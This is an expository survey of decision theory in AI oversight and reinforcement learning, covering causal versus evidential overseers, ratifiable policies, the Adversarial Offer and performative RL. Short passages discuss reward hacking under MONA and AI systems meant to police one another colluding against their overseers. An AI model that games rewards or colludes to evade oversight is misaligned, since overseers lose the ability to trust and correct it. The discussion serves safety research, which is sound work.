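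### When the overseer sees only the act

Now suppose the overseer observes nothing useful beyond the act, so that o drops out of both formulas. She scores the act at E[U | a, x] or E[U | do(a), x]. With an evidential agent and an evidential overseer, the law of total expectation again gives

E[R | a] = Σ P(x | a) · E[U | a, x] = E[U | a]

If the overseer scores causally, the derivation needs one more step:

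1. The evidential agent's expected score is E[R | a] = Σ P(x | a) · E[U | do(a), x].
2. The private information is independent of the act, so P(x | a) = P(x) = P(x | do(a)).
3. The expected score is therefore Σ P(x | do(a)) · E[U | do(a), x], which equals E[U | do(a)].

This evidential agent behaves exactly as a follower of CDT would.

A causal agent calculates the same expected scores as an evidential one. The score now depends only on the act and on X, and the act is no evidence about X. The expected score is therefore the same whether the act is observed or set from outside, so E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a]. The overseer has already decided whether the score counts the correlation with the prediction, and both kinds of agent choose the act with the highest expected score.

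These are all eight combinations:

| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's scoring | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | CDT | Evidential | CDT |
| The outcome | CDT | Causal | CDT |
| The outcome | EDT | Evidential | EDT |
| The outcome | EDT | Causal | EDT |
| Only the act | CDT | Evidential | EDT |
| Only the act | CDT | Causal | CDT |
| Only the act | EDT | Evidential | EDT |
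| Only the act | EDT | Causal | CDT |

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave questions of decision theory to the overseer must have her score each act before she learns anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. He notes that Christiano considers it essential for the overseer to look only at the act. Yet the Arbital article lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources that Hugh could use. If hindsight includes seeing the outcome, the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory rather than the overseer's, and its designers have locked that theory in.

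### The causal overseer's dilemma

Causalists and evidentialists agree that once an agent has taken both boxes, the million is probably missing. Causalists deny only that the agent should have used this expectation to choose. But an overseer's formula both estimates the payoff after the agent has acted and guides the agent's choice, because the agent chooses based on the scores the overseer will give.

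Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate, the overseer never sees the money, and she was initially undecided about what the agent would do.

| Act | Her best estimate of the money received | Her causal score |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $501,000 |

If a causal overseer reports her best estimates, the agent takes one box, which she considers a mistake. To make it take both, she has to credit it with $400,000 more than she thinks it received. Oesterheld suggests that she might accept this inaccuracy, since her main goal is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly. An evidential overseer doesn't have this problem, because the formula she considers accurate is also the one she wants the agent to use.

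The dilemma is less serious in Newcomb's problem if the overseer is sure beforehand that the agent will take both boxes. She then thinks there is only a 10% chance that the million is there, so her causal scores are $101,000 for two-boxing and $100,000 for one-boxing. The score for two-boxing matches her best estimate. The score for one-boxing is far too low, but the agent never receives it. This works because two-boxing is ratifiable, meaning that it has the higher causal score even when she is sure the agent will choose it.

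The overseer could also avoid the dilemma by looking at the money before scoring, since the two formulas would then agree. But she would need an agent that already follows CDT.

### Scoring the Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld published this result two years before he and Conitzer published the Adversarial Offer, but it applies directly to that problem. The agent can buy one of two $1 boxes or decline, which always scores $0. A seller who predicts the agent's choice with 75% accuracy has put $3 in each box that she expected it not to buy. Suppose the agent and the overseer are both sure that the agent will buy a box, and think it equally likely to buy either.

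| What the overseer sees | Whose theory decides | That theory | Expected score for buying a box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of the box | The agent's | EDT | −$0.25 | Decline |
| The contents of the box | The agent's | CDT | $0.69 | Buy |
| Only the act | The overseer's | EDT | −$0.25 | Decline |
| Only the act | The overseer's | CDT | $0.69 | Buy |

An overseer who sees only the act and scores it causally therefore makes either kind of agent buy. This result doesn't depend on the even credences, because the proof that some box is worth at least 50 cents to a causal buyer also applies to the overseer's scores. Over a thousand purchases, she would award about $690 while the agent lost about $250 of real money.

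An evidential agent would decline the seller's offer on its own, so this overseer makes it exploitable. Conversely, an evidential overseer who sees only the act protects a causal agent from the seller. A seller would therefore need to know how the overseer scores acts, and could ignore the agent's decision theory.

The causal overseer can't escape her dilemma by anticipating the agent's choice. No option is ratifiable, meaning that none still scores highest once she is sure the agent will choose it. If she is sure that it will buy one box, for example, she gives the other a higher score and the agent buys that one instead. Whichever box it buys scores at least 50 cents, even though her best estimate of the result is a loss of 25 cents.

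*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that answer questions. An evaluator either observes the true answer or bases her feedback on her best guess. The paper proves that if her feedback errs in a learnable pattern, a robustly capable agent will generalise in undesirable ways. The causal overseer's scores also err in a learnable pattern, although she chose the formula deliberately.

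An overseer may also adopt one of the formulas without meaning to. MacDermott and colleagues explain that she can estimate causal values by assigning acts to agents at random, provided that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. To estimate evidential values, she only has to record what happens to similar agents that choose for themselves. In the Adversarial Offer, sales records will show that 25% of purchased boxes were full. If the overseer instead runs an experiment that makes agents buy a random box, she will find that a higher share are full, because the seller couldn't foresee the assignments. Both data sets are accurate, but scores based on the experiment would teach the agent to buy.

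A causalist may want the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but refuse the Adversarial Offer. She could score acts by the worst-case rule from the previous section, which recommends both choices if her set of credences is wide enough. If she sees only the act and has no private information, each act has a fixed score, so either kind of agent will follow her scores. Oesterheld's proofs don't cover this rule in general, because they use the law of total expectation, which applies only when both theories compute expected utilities.

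### Overseers who see part of the outcome

Oesterheld analyses only the two extremes and expects real overseers to learn something from both the act and the world. A simple mixture shows what can happen. Suppose the overseer opens the purchased box with probability s before scoring, and otherwise scores the act alone. With the same credences as before, the expected scores for buying are:

| Agent | Overseer's scoring | Expected score for buying | The agent buys if |
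|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Evidential | 0.69s − 0.25(1 − s) | s is above about 27% |
| EDT | Causal | −0.25s + 0.69(1 − s) | s is below about 73% |

If the agent and the overseer use the same decision theory, the probability of inspection doesn't affect the agent's choice. This fits Oesterheld's advice that designers who want the overseer to look at both the act and the world should make the two theories match. Otherwise, a change that seems unrelated to decision theory, such as more frequent inspections, can change what the agent does.

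Designers already have to choose how much of the outcome an overseer should see. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) train language-model agents to take steps that an overseer approves of, without letting rewards from later steps influence the training of earlier ones. They want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies this method as one of the few proposals for limiting an AI's optimisation that researchers have tested in frontier systems.

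Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval score. At one end, the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself after the agent's step. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. She could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, or play out the rest of the task in a simulator. At the far end, she lets the agent finish in the real environment and bases her score on the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

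They expect scores that depend more on outcomes to raise measured rewards but reduce safety, because the agent may find strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. This is a safety reason to score steps by prediction, and it is unrelated to Newcomb's problem. If Oesterheld's result carries over, the overseer's decision theory matters most when she scores by prediction, and she has to decide whether to treat a step as evidence about its circumstances when she predicts where it will lead.

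Scoring only the act may also help prevent collusion between AI systems. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems meant to police one another could collude against their overseers if their decision theories let them cooperate where causal agents would not. If each agent's score depends only on its own act, one agent can't raise another's score by cooperating. When the overseer scores what she sees in the world, other agents can affect the score, so the agents' decision theories can again influence whether they cooperate.

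### Sequences of decisions and learning

Oesterheld's model covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. He leaves open whether the result holds when an agent receives scores at several stages. The Opt-Out scenario, in which the agent can pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer, shows that this depends on how the agent combines its scores.

Suppose the overseer scores each day's act causally and sees only the acts. On Monday she foresees that the agent will buy a box on Tuesday, so she scores refusing to pay at −$0.25 and paying at −$0.20. An agent that maximises each day's score separately pays, and so loses $0.20 for certain, whichever theory it follows. An agent that maximises the sum of both days' scores refuses, because it expects a score of at least $0.50 on Tuesday, for a total of at least $0.25. It then buys a box and loses $0.25 on average.

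*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) had already extended both theories to sequences of acts, but nobody seems to have combined such an extension with Oesterheld's overseer. Earlier work on agents' incentives assumed CDT. MacDermott and colleagues hope their causal graphs will help researchers analyse the incentives of agents with different decision theories, but they don't do that analysis themselves.

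The model also leaves out correlations that have no causal explanation, such as the match between two copies of a program when one already knows their shared code. Oesterheld expects similar results for these cases but doesn't prove them.

Finally, Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows either CDT or EDT. A reinforcement learner has to form its expectations from the rewards it receives, and he leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes its choices.

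## Learners that estimate the value of single acts

A reinforcement learner starts with no decision theory and no model of the predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what a widely used kind of learner does when its rewards depend on both the act it chooses and how it tends to choose.

### How a value-based learner works

A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it will get if it performs act a in state s and then continues as usual. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each act, the learner moves the estimate towards what happened. In Q-learning, a standard method, the update is

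Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and "max" picks the highest estimate among the acts a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. In a problem with one state where only the immediate reward counts, the new estimate is (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · r. With α = 0.1, a loss of $1 lowers an estimate of $0.50 to $0.35. If α is 1/n on the nth trial of an act, the estimate is the average of all the rewards from that act.

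The learner gets no new information about acts it doesn't perform, so it has to explore. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the act with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the others. A *softmax* learner takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the act's estimate and β is the "temperature". If two acts have estimates of 1 and 0, a softmax learner takes the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. Bell and colleagues mostly assume that ε or β shrinks towards zero, so the learner explores less and less.

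### Newcomblike decision processes

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes the environment as a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and act. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which these probabilities can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which is its probability of taking each act in each state.

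They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the results will probably favour careful driving. But if a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can safely cut in front of these cars. Researchers have reported people bullying cautious self-driving cars. The random trials measured the effect of driving carefully on one day, which differs from the effect of being known to drive carefully.

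Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The transparent box holds 5 units and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing is then worth 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5, so two-boxing is worth 5 more under every policy. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

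which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

This predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which act the agent will draw from them. In most versions of the problem, the predictor predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that those versions are ordinary Markov decision processes, because the average reward depends only on the act. A learner that averages its rewards will therefore estimate a higher value for one-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learning algorithms learned to make the choice with the highest expected reward in Newcomb's problem.

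A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same distinction for a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a learner. Normally each copy draws its act separately, so one copy's draw carries no information about the other's, and defecting earns more reward under any given policy. If the trainer makes both copies use the same random numbers, they always act alike, and cooperating earns more reward.

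Bell and colleagues consider it more realistic for AI that the predictor knows only the probabilities of the agent's actions. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code may know its probabilities without knowing the next draw. But if they also know the starting value of its random number generator, they can predict the draws too.

### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

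If a learner's policy approaches a limit and its estimates become accurate for that limit, every act the limiting policy takes with positive probability must have the highest value of all the available acts under that policy. Otherwise, the estimates would eventually show that another act was worth more, the learner would take the worse act less often, and its policy would move away from the limit.

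Bell and colleagues call such a policy *strongly ratifiable*. They prove that if a value-based learner becomes greedy in the limit and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. Three common update rules, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, produce accurate estimates if the learner tries every act infinitely often, the learning rates are suitable, and the process is *continuous*. In a continuous process, a small change in the policy never makes the rewards or transitions jump.

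In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. A learner that settles on a policy therefore earns 5, when it could have earned 10. It behaves like a follower of CDT because it compares the acts under its current policy, and under that policy the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever act it takes.

A problem may have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. In one coordination game, two players receive 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the other player draws its act from the learner's policy, the learner can settle on always choosing a or always choosing b. Once it settles on b, choosing a earns nothing, because the other player is choosing b too. A third policy, choosing a one time in three, is also ratifiable but earns only 0.67 on average.

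Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Their proof assigns to each policy the set of policies that use only acts that are best under that policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable. Continuity is often a reasonable assumption, because even a predictor with the agent's code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code many times.

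A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker restriction. The acts it still takes must be equally good, but an act it has abandoned may be better. Every policy that always takes the same act in a given state meets this restriction, including one-boxing. A learner could therefore one-box forever because unlucky early results led it to abandon two-boxing.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the learning version of Death in Damascus, the value of going to a city is 10 times the probability that the policy chooses the other city. The only strongly ratifiable policy, which is also the best policy, chooses each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner can't converge to this policy because it always strongly favours the city with the higher estimated value.

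A softmax learner can mix the two cities evenly, but at high temperatures it would do so even if it had learned nothing. To distinguish learned mixing from the effect of temperature, Bell and colleagues simulated Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which the agent gets 5 instead of 0 if it meets Death in Aleppo. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability q, Damascus is worth 10q and Aleppo 10 − 5q. The two are equal, at 6.67, when q = ⅔. Going to Aleppo with that probability is again the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

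On the nth round, they set the temperature to 1/n^α, where α is the speed of cooling, not the learning rate. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, since a learner that always goes to Aleppo would value it at only 5. They made at least 20,000 runs at each cooling speed. The learner reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate had a clear kink at α = ½.

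The noise in the estimates may explain the kink. To go to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus, a softmax learner needs its two estimates to differ by 0.69β. After 5,000 rounds that is about 0.05 if α = 0.3, and about 0.01 if α = ½. The random error in an average of n rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If the temperature β falls faster than that, the error becomes large compared with the required difference, and the city the learner favours depends on chance.

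Bell and colleagues prove that even a slowly cooling softmax learner almost surely never converges in the "Repellor Problem" they constructed. The problem has three acts, and its only strongly ratifiable policy takes each a third of the time. Near that policy, an act's value is roughly five times its own probability plus that of the next act in the cycle. Suppose the learner takes the acts with probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%. The acts are then worth about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.93, so the learner takes the first act even more often and moves further from the even mixture.

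A simpler example is loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and its opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as the learner. Always playing the same move is the best policy, because every round is then a draw. But if the learner always plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper would win, so the policy isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move with probability 1/3, which averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the lowest average of any policy.

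Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners don't converge in this game. They have no proof, but five simulated runs supported the conjecture. In five runs with an epsilon-greedy learner that explored 1% of the time, the learner played mostly one move, switched to the move that beats it, and then switched again, taking longer each time. The intervals grow because the estimates are averages over the whole history, so it takes more new rounds to change them as the history gets longer.

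### The Adversarial Offer when the seller predicts the act

Bell and colleagues' framework can be used to work out what a learner would do when faced with the Adversarial Offer, though they don't discuss this case themselves. The seller again charges $1 for a box and puts $3 in each box that she expects the learner not to buy. The learner faces the offer many times and sees only what it gains or loses.

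Suppose first that she foresees each act with 75% accuracy, including acts the learner takes to explore. Buying a box then loses an average of $0.25 and declining always yields $0, whatever the learner's policy. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the learner eventually learns to decline. Learning may take a while, because a lucky first purchase raises the estimate for that box to $2, and the learner then needs three losses in a row to bring the average below zero. If it keeps exploring 1% of the time, it will lose about $2.50 per thousand offers.

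The learner learns the value of a box only from occasions when it bought that box, and on 75% of those occasions the seller had predicted the purchase. It therefore acts as an evidential decision maker would, although it doesn't reason about causation.

The result changes if the learner can look into both boxes after every offer and update both estimates with what each box would have paid. Then the proof that a follower of CDT buys a box also applies to the learner, with past frequencies in place of credences. The learner always values at least one box at 50 cents or more, so it keeps buying and loses an average of 25 cents. The extra information makes it exploitable because its estimate for each box now includes payoffs from occasions when it did not buy that box.

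A Q-learner that sees only its own rewards is also safe in the Opt-Out scenario, where it can pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer. Its estimate for refusing to pay depends on its highest estimate for Tuesday, which is never below $0 because declining Tuesday's offer always earns exactly $0. Once it has tried paying and lost 20 cents, it pays again only when it explores.

### When the seller knows only the policy

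Now suppose that the seller knows the learner's probabilities but can't foresee the draw. She predicts by making a separate draw from the same policy. If the learner buys box i with probability p(i), that box is full with probability 1 − p(i), and buying it is worth

3 × (1 − p(i)) − 1 = 2 − 3p(i)

dollars. Declining is still worth $0.

A strongly ratifiable policy always buys a box. Declining would be as good as buying only if both boxes were worth $0 or less, and the learner would then have to buy each with a probability of at least ⅔, which is impossible. If it bought one box more often, the other would be worth more, so it must buy each half the time. Each box is then worth $2 − $3 × ½ = $0.50.

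The best policy is instead to take each of the three options with probability ⅓, as it is for the buyer who might be the seller's simulation.

| Policy | Average gain per offer | Strongly ratifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy B1 | −$1.00 | No |
| Always decline | $0 | No |
| Buy each box half the time | $0.50 | Yes |
| Buy B1, buy B2 or decline, ⅓ each | $0.67 | No |

Under the best policy, a box is worth $1 and declining is worth $0, so the learner will shift toward buying more often. Its estimates don't account for the fact that the boxes are worth $1 because it declines one time in three. A softmax learner with a very high temperature would at first choose almost evenly among the three options, which is close to the best policy. If it then settled on the ratifiable policy, its average gain would fall from 67 cents to 50 cents as it learned.

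The seller loses money on either policy, because she can't tell which box the learner will draw. Suppose instead that she foresees the draw with probability s and otherwise samples from the policy. A box is then worth 3(1 − s)(1 − p(i)) − 1 dollars, and the ratifiable policy depends on s:

| Probability that she foresees the draw | Ratifiable policy | Average gain per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | Buy each box half the time | $0.50 − $1.50s |
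| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | Sometimes buy and sometimes decline | $0 |
| Above ⅔ | Always decline | $0 |

The seller doesn't profit in any of these cases, because declining is always worth $0 and every act in a strongly ratifiable policy must be at least as good as declining. If the learner settles and its estimates are accurate, the seller can profit only while the learner is still learning or when it explores. A follower of CDT lacks this protection because it can value a box by credences that don't match what it gets when it buys.

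The seller could also leave both boxes empty whenever the learner randomises at all. A learner that keeps exploring always randomises a little, so it finds every box empty and learns to decline. Always declining isn't ratifiable here, because the seller would fill both boxes for a learner that was certain to decline. The theorem doesn't apply because the process isn't continuous. The learner's estimates approach −$1 per box and never reflect the $2 it could gain if it stopped exploring completely.

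### What an epsilon-greedy learner does in the long run

An epsilon-greedy learner almost always takes the act with the highest estimated value, so it can't buy each box with probability 1/2 on any one occasion. If the seller samples from the learner's policy, the policy therefore never converges. The frequencies with which the learner takes each act over its whole history may still converge.

Bell and colleagues prove three conditions on such frequencies for problems with one state, assuming that exploration dies away:

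- All the acts that keep a positive frequency must pay the same amount, where each act's pay is measured while the learner takes that act all the time.
- If several acts keep a positive frequency, each must have an alternative that is at least as good while the learner is mostly taking it. Otherwise the learner could stay with that act forever.
- If the learner tests an act infinitely often but its frequency still falls to zero, there must be a reason. Either the act is no better than the usual acts while the learner is mostly taking one of them, or it pays less than they do when the learner takes it all the time.

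The third condition also assumes that the learner doesn't concentrate its exploration in unusual periods. Applying the conditions to the Adversarial Offer requires the value of each act under each policy that the learner may be close to:

| Act the learner mostly takes | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $0 |
| Decline | $2 | $2 | $0 |

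If the frequencies converge, the learner must decline almost every time. Always buying the same box pays −$1 and always declining pays $0, so by the first condition the learner can't keep both buying and declining with positive frequency. If it kept only buying, the frequency of declining would fall to zero. By the third condition, declining would then have to be worth −$1 or less in one of the first two rows, or pay less than −$1 when the learner always declines. This is impossible because declining is worth $0 in every row.

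While the learner mostly declines, the seller fills both boxes, so an exploratory purchase usually gains $2 and raises the learner's estimate of that box's value above zero. The learner then starts buying the box, but the seller foresees this and the learner loses $1 on each purchase. After about two such losses, the estimate falls back to zero and the learner declines again. Each exploratory purchase therefore leads to about two more purchases. A learner that explores 1% of the time will buy on about 3% of offers and roughly break even, whereas choosing between the boxes at random with equal probability would earn it an average of 50 cents per offer.

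The frequency conditions are less informative about loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Each move yields 0 if the learner always plays it, and each has a better alternative, so the first two conditions allow all three moves to keep a positive frequency. Bell and colleagues still believe that an epsilon-greedy learner's frequencies don't converge in this game. They plotted the direction in which the frequencies tend to change and found no point that seemed to be an attractor.

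### Later work on policies that change their environment

A separate line of research reached the same problem from practical examples. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) consider cases such as a recommender system that changes its users' habits. They call a policy *performatively stable* if it is the best policy in the environment it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if no other policy would earn more once the environment had responded to that other policy. Performative stability corresponds to ratifiability. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) credit Bell and colleagues with first proposing such a setting.

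An example from Mandal and colleagues closely resembles Newcomb's problem. A policy takes act a with probability θ and act b otherwise. The reward is ½ − kθ for a and ½ + kθ for b. For k = 0.2, always taking b is stable and gives an average reward of 0.5 per round, but taking a one time in four gives 0.525. They prove that a learner can reach a stable policy by repeatedly retraining on data from its latest environment, if the environment responds smoothly and the learner's objective has a strong enough penalty term.

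Stable solutions can be hard to find without such conditions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when a model's predictions change the data they are about, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Researchers don't expect an efficient algorithm for that problem. So a proof that a ratifiable policy exists, such as Bell and colleagues', doesn't by itself provide a practical way to compute one.

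*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this difficulty by requiring only a stable mixture of models, rather than a single stable model. In one of its examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than ½ and 1 otherwise, so no single prediction is stable and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A *no-regret* learner does nearly as well, on average and in the long run, as the best fixed choice would have done on the same data. The paper proves that drawing at random from all the models such a learner has used gives an approximately stable mixture, even if the data respond to the model in sudden jumps.

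When the seller in the Adversarial Offer knows only the policy, a no-regret learner is guaranteed to average at least about 50 cents per offer in the long run. This is because always buying one particular box would have earned at least 50 cents per offer, given how she actually filled the boxes. An epsilon-greedy learner that roughly breaks even doesn't have the no-regret property. The guarantee disappears if the seller can foresee the draw, because the boxes she fills then depend on the act the learner takes.

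Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extends this approach to problems with many states, where the environment's response can change which states the learner reaches. Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability:

- A mixture of policies is *globally* stable if no other policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture creates.
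- It is *locally* stable if changing what it does in each state would bring no improvement, where each state counts according to how often the current policies visit it.

Mandal proves that a simple learning rule always approaches local stability, however the environment responds. The guaranteed bound on the remaining gap halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Global stability isn't always possible. In one example, where a chain of states leads to either a rewarding or a worthless end state, some mixtures are locally stable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If the policy can change the chances of moving between states only by a limited amount, another rule gets close to global stability, but a gap may remain however long it learns.

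The earlier theorem applies only to states that a learner visits infinitely often, and shows that the learner's policy is ratifiable in those states. A learner that rarely reaches some part of its environment may look stable because it has little evidence about what happens there.

Neither kind of stability makes a policy optimal. Two recent methods look for the optimal policy directly, taking into account how the environment responds. Basu and colleagues calculate how changing the policy would alter the rewards and transitions as well as the acts. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rewards of nearby policies, each in the environment it creates. They prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment's response is smooth, and weak enough relative to a term that rewards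 randomness. The environment responds strongly in the Adversarial Offer, so the proof may not apply there, but comparing nearby policies would at least show that declining more often makes the boxes more valuable.

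## Learners that compare whole policies, and language models

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that compares single acts drifts towards two-boxing, even though always taking one box earns twice as much as always taking both. Comparing whole policies favours one-boxing instead. An agent that takes one box with probability p averages 5 + 5p units, so if many agents with different values of p play and the most successful ones multiply, the average p will rise.

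Albert and Heiner's *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (2001) studies a population of this kind, matching predictors at random with players of two types. One type allows for its own predictability when it calculates expected utilities and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. The predictors can observe a player's type, and evolution then favours the one-boxers. The paper also includes a causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation.

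Selection of this kind can work quickly. Suppose that 1% of players take one box and the predictor is 90% accurate, so that one-boxers win $900,000 on average and two-boxers win $101,000. If each type multiplies in proportion to its average winnings, one-boxers make up 8% of the next generation, 45% of the second and 88% of the third. In the Adversarial Offer, the same process would favour people who decline to buy, since buyers lose 25 cents on average.

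The result depends on predictors being able to tell one-boxers from two-boxers. If they couldn't, both types would find the million equally often, and two-boxers would end up $1,000 richer on average. A causalist can also accept the result, since a player's type influences the prediction.

### Doing what has worked well

A single learner can reach a similar result from its own experience. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers a learner that follows the "law of effect", which means that in each problem it chooses the act that high rewards followed in past problems with a similar structure. The proof, which Oesterheld calls trivial, is that the average reward after an act estimates E[U | a], the quantity EDT maximises. The learner doesn't need to estimate what a different act would have earned, which no record could show.

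*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a 2016 experiment in which an underwater robot has to decide whether to repair an oil leak while a partner decides about a second leak. The robot loses 2,000 if both repair, 4,000 if only the robot does, 1,000 if only the partner does, and 3,000 if neither does. Not repairing is better by 1,000 whatever the partner does. But if the partner's choice matches the robot's with probability m, repairing has the higher expected value whenever m is above 0.75. Over 10,000 rounds, the learners came to repair when m was high and not to repair when it was low, and chose more or less at random when it was near 0.75.

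The law of effect leaves open which past problems count as similar. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities. Suppose half the agents take one box 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time:

| | Average for agents with p = 0.9 | Average for agents with p = 0.1 | Average in the pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Both boxes | 14 | 6 | 6.8 |

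Two-boxing earns 5 more within each group, but it earns less in the pooled records because most one-boxing comes from agents whose opaque box is usually full. A learner that pools everyone's results will take one box, while a learner that sees only the results of its current policy will learn to take both. Oesterheld's result is therefore compatible with Bell and colleagues' theorem about ratifiable policies.

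How a learner groups its records also matters when it receives evidence before acting. In XOR Blackmail, a learner that looks only at homeowners who received the letter will find that payers lost far less than refusers, so it will pay, as EDT recommends. A process that compares whole policies across all homeowners will favour refusing, because refusers lose less on average. Selecting whole policies therefore agrees with EDT in the original Newcomb problem, but not in every problem where the agent receives evidence first.

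*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) introduces an environment in which this difference causes a large loss of reward. On a quarter of turns the agent sees a button, and earns 1 for pushing it or loses 1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns there is no button, and the environment simulates the agent to check whether it would have pushed one. If so, the agent loses 1, and otherwise it gains 1. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps. On turns with a button, pushing always earns more, and the agent's observations on the other turns don't show why it is losing.

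Doing what has worked also requires the learner to receive the real payoffs. If an overseer's scores replace them, her scoring rule can determine what the learner does. The learner must also test its policies fairly. Suppose an agent picks a number from a list each round and receives that number as its reward. One policy picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above ½, if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy mostly on lists with no number above ½, and the second mostly on lists that have one, it will wrongly conclude that the second is better.

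### Agents that test promises against rewards

Random testing would remove this bias, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) don't want rationality to depend on access to randomness. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, they instead require the agent to predict its rewards and check rival predictions.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the theory with a Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between a safe option that pays ½ and a risky option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows every logical truth would know what it will choose. If it knows it will choose the safe option, the risky option is worth 1, so it should switch. If it knows it will choose the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it should switch back. No such agent can always choose the option it knows to be best,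 so Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard for learning over a long sequence of problems.

In round t, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as e(t) and receives r(t), which lies between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward h(t). The agent has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the average of e(t) − r(t) must not stay above zero.
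- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the sum of r(t) − h(t) over those tests falls without limit.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, these conditions lead the agent to the safe option:

1. One hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises ½. Every test pays exactly ½, so the sum stays at zero.
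2. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its own estimate must be at least ½ in all but finitely many rounds.
3. Since it must not overestimate, it has to earn at least ½ on average in the long run.
4. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which it does so must shrink to zero.

The argument does not use the value that the risky option would have had if the agent had chosen differently. That value tempts a follower of CDT, but no test can confirm it.

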